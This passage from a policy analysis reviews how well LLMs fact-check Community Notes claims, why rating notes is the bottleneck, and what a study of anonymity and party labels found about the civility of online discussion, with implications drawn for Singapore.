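The score gives equal weight to true and false claims, so a model can't do well by calling everything true. Web search helped every model that had it. Extra reasoning helped less reliably, and it made both Qwen3 models worse. This makes sense for claims about recent events, because more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

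A score of 83.8 may also be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. When the researchers independently checked a sample of claims, their judgement matched the label taken from the note only 90.3 per cent of the time. Some disagreements concerned contested matters such as the status of Kashmir, where a model could lose points for a reasonable answer. On the other hand, the models checked the 2025 claims in 2026, when fact-checks of many of them were probably already online.

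The pessimistic result from ModBench looks out of date for English posts about American politics, at least when a model can search the web. That strengthens the policy article's case for tools that warn users about doubtful content. The case for AI systems that correct falsehoods on their own is weaker, because a tool that gets one claim in six wrong would wrongly correct many true posts.

The main bottleneck may be rating notes, not writing them. In GitSearch's data on US politics, about 92 per cent of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. X now lets AI systems submit notes, and Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of recent notes, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. More AI-written notes could just lengthen the queue. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and LLMs write notes while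 only people decide which ones appear. This keeps a human check on mistakes, but it doesn't by itself produce more raters.

For Singapore, the most obvious gap is language. CommunityFact covers only the five languages with the most helpful notes, which leaves out Chinese, Malay and Tamil. With web search, Grok-4.3 scored higher on political claims in Japanese (88.5) than in English (86.1) or Spanish (80.2). With scores this uneven, it is hard to guess how a model would do in Tamil without testing it.

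GitSearch and CommunityFact both leave out posts that depend on pictures or video, which is just as much of a problem because the falsehoods that worried Singapore in 2026 were largely videos. A tool could check a transcript of one of the fake Jack Ma videos, but neither study shows how well that would work.

Community Notes also needs many raters who usually disagree with each other, and a small country may not have enough of them on X to rate notes on local stories. POFMA doesn't depend on raters, but readers who distrust the government may distrust POFMA corrections. None of these studies measured whether Singaporeans would believe an AI-written note more than an official one.

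### Anonymity and party labels

A common proposal for improving the tone of online argument is to make people use their real names. In *Beyond Anonymity*, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Lecheler, Jaidka and colleagues tested this idea on a social media platform they had built. They distinguished personal anonymity, where others can't tell who someone is, from social anonymity, where others can't tell which group someone belongs to. A Twitter user with a pseudonym and #MAGA in their profile is personally but not socially anonymous.

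The researchers varied both on their platform, using political party as the group. Participants discussed gun control in 2019 and early 2020, when mass shootings were a major issue in the US. According to NUS's summary of the study, *Behind Anonymity* (2022), the team measured constructiveness, justification and incivility. In Jaidka's work, constructiveness generally means using logic to move towards agreement, and justification means backing up claims with evidence.

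Personal anonymity did not make people ruder or the discussion worse. Showing people's political parties had the most positive effect, and discussions were most rational when users could see each other's party but not each other's identity. The abstract quoted in the University of Vienna's *New Publication* reports that this combination also reduced incivility.

The researchers' main explanation is that people whose group is displayed feel pressure to behave as a good member of that group should. They also suggest that personal anonymity makes people less motivated to process information, so they engage less and have fewer chances to be rude. The difference matters for platforms because the label improves the conversation if people are following a group norm, but if they are losing interest, some of the civility comes from people talking less. The rise in rationality favours the first explanation,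 though both could be partly right.

If group norms explain the result, it depends on what those norms are. Supporters of a party who admire insults might behave worse when their party is shown. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues, in an essay on anonymity and lies, that the effects of identifying people depend on social norms and on what a platform lets people do. In a separate experiment, *The impact of anonymity and issue controversiality*, researchers expected anonymity to lower the quality of online discussion but found that it doesn't necessarily do so. There is therefore some independent support for the finding that anonymity needn't do harm, but less for the benefit of party labels.

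The study also found only a weak negative correlation between rationality and incivility. The ChangeMyView rankings suggest something similar, since the more persuasive human replies were also less polite. A platform that judges its discussions by counting insults will therefore misjudge rude comments that are well argued and polite ones that say little.

Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence for Jaidka's general view that a platform's design shapes political talk, and it counts against using real-name rules to curb incivility. Such rules might still help the authorities trace someone who spreads a dangerous rumour. The study can't support any claim about misinformation, because a civil and well-reasoned comment can still be false.

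Party labels would probably work differently in Singapore. Some opposition voters may have kept quiet about their vote in the 2025 election survey, and people who won't tell a pollster how they voted are unlikely to put it on a profile, even under a pseudonym. Many would leave the label blank, which might make the discussion look more one-sided than the country is. Some of Singapore's most sensitive arguments are also about race and immigration, where the relevant group isn't a party. Labelling comments with users' race or nationality could easily make those arguments worse, and an experiment on American gun control provides no evidence that it wouldn't.

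AI adds a difficulty the researchers didn't face in 2019. An account with no name and a party badge is easy to fake, and someone running hundreds of AI accounts could give each one whichever badge suits the purpose. Readers would then learn the group's norms partly from accounts that don't belong to it. A platform could privately check that each user is a real person and show only the party, but users would have to trust it with their names.
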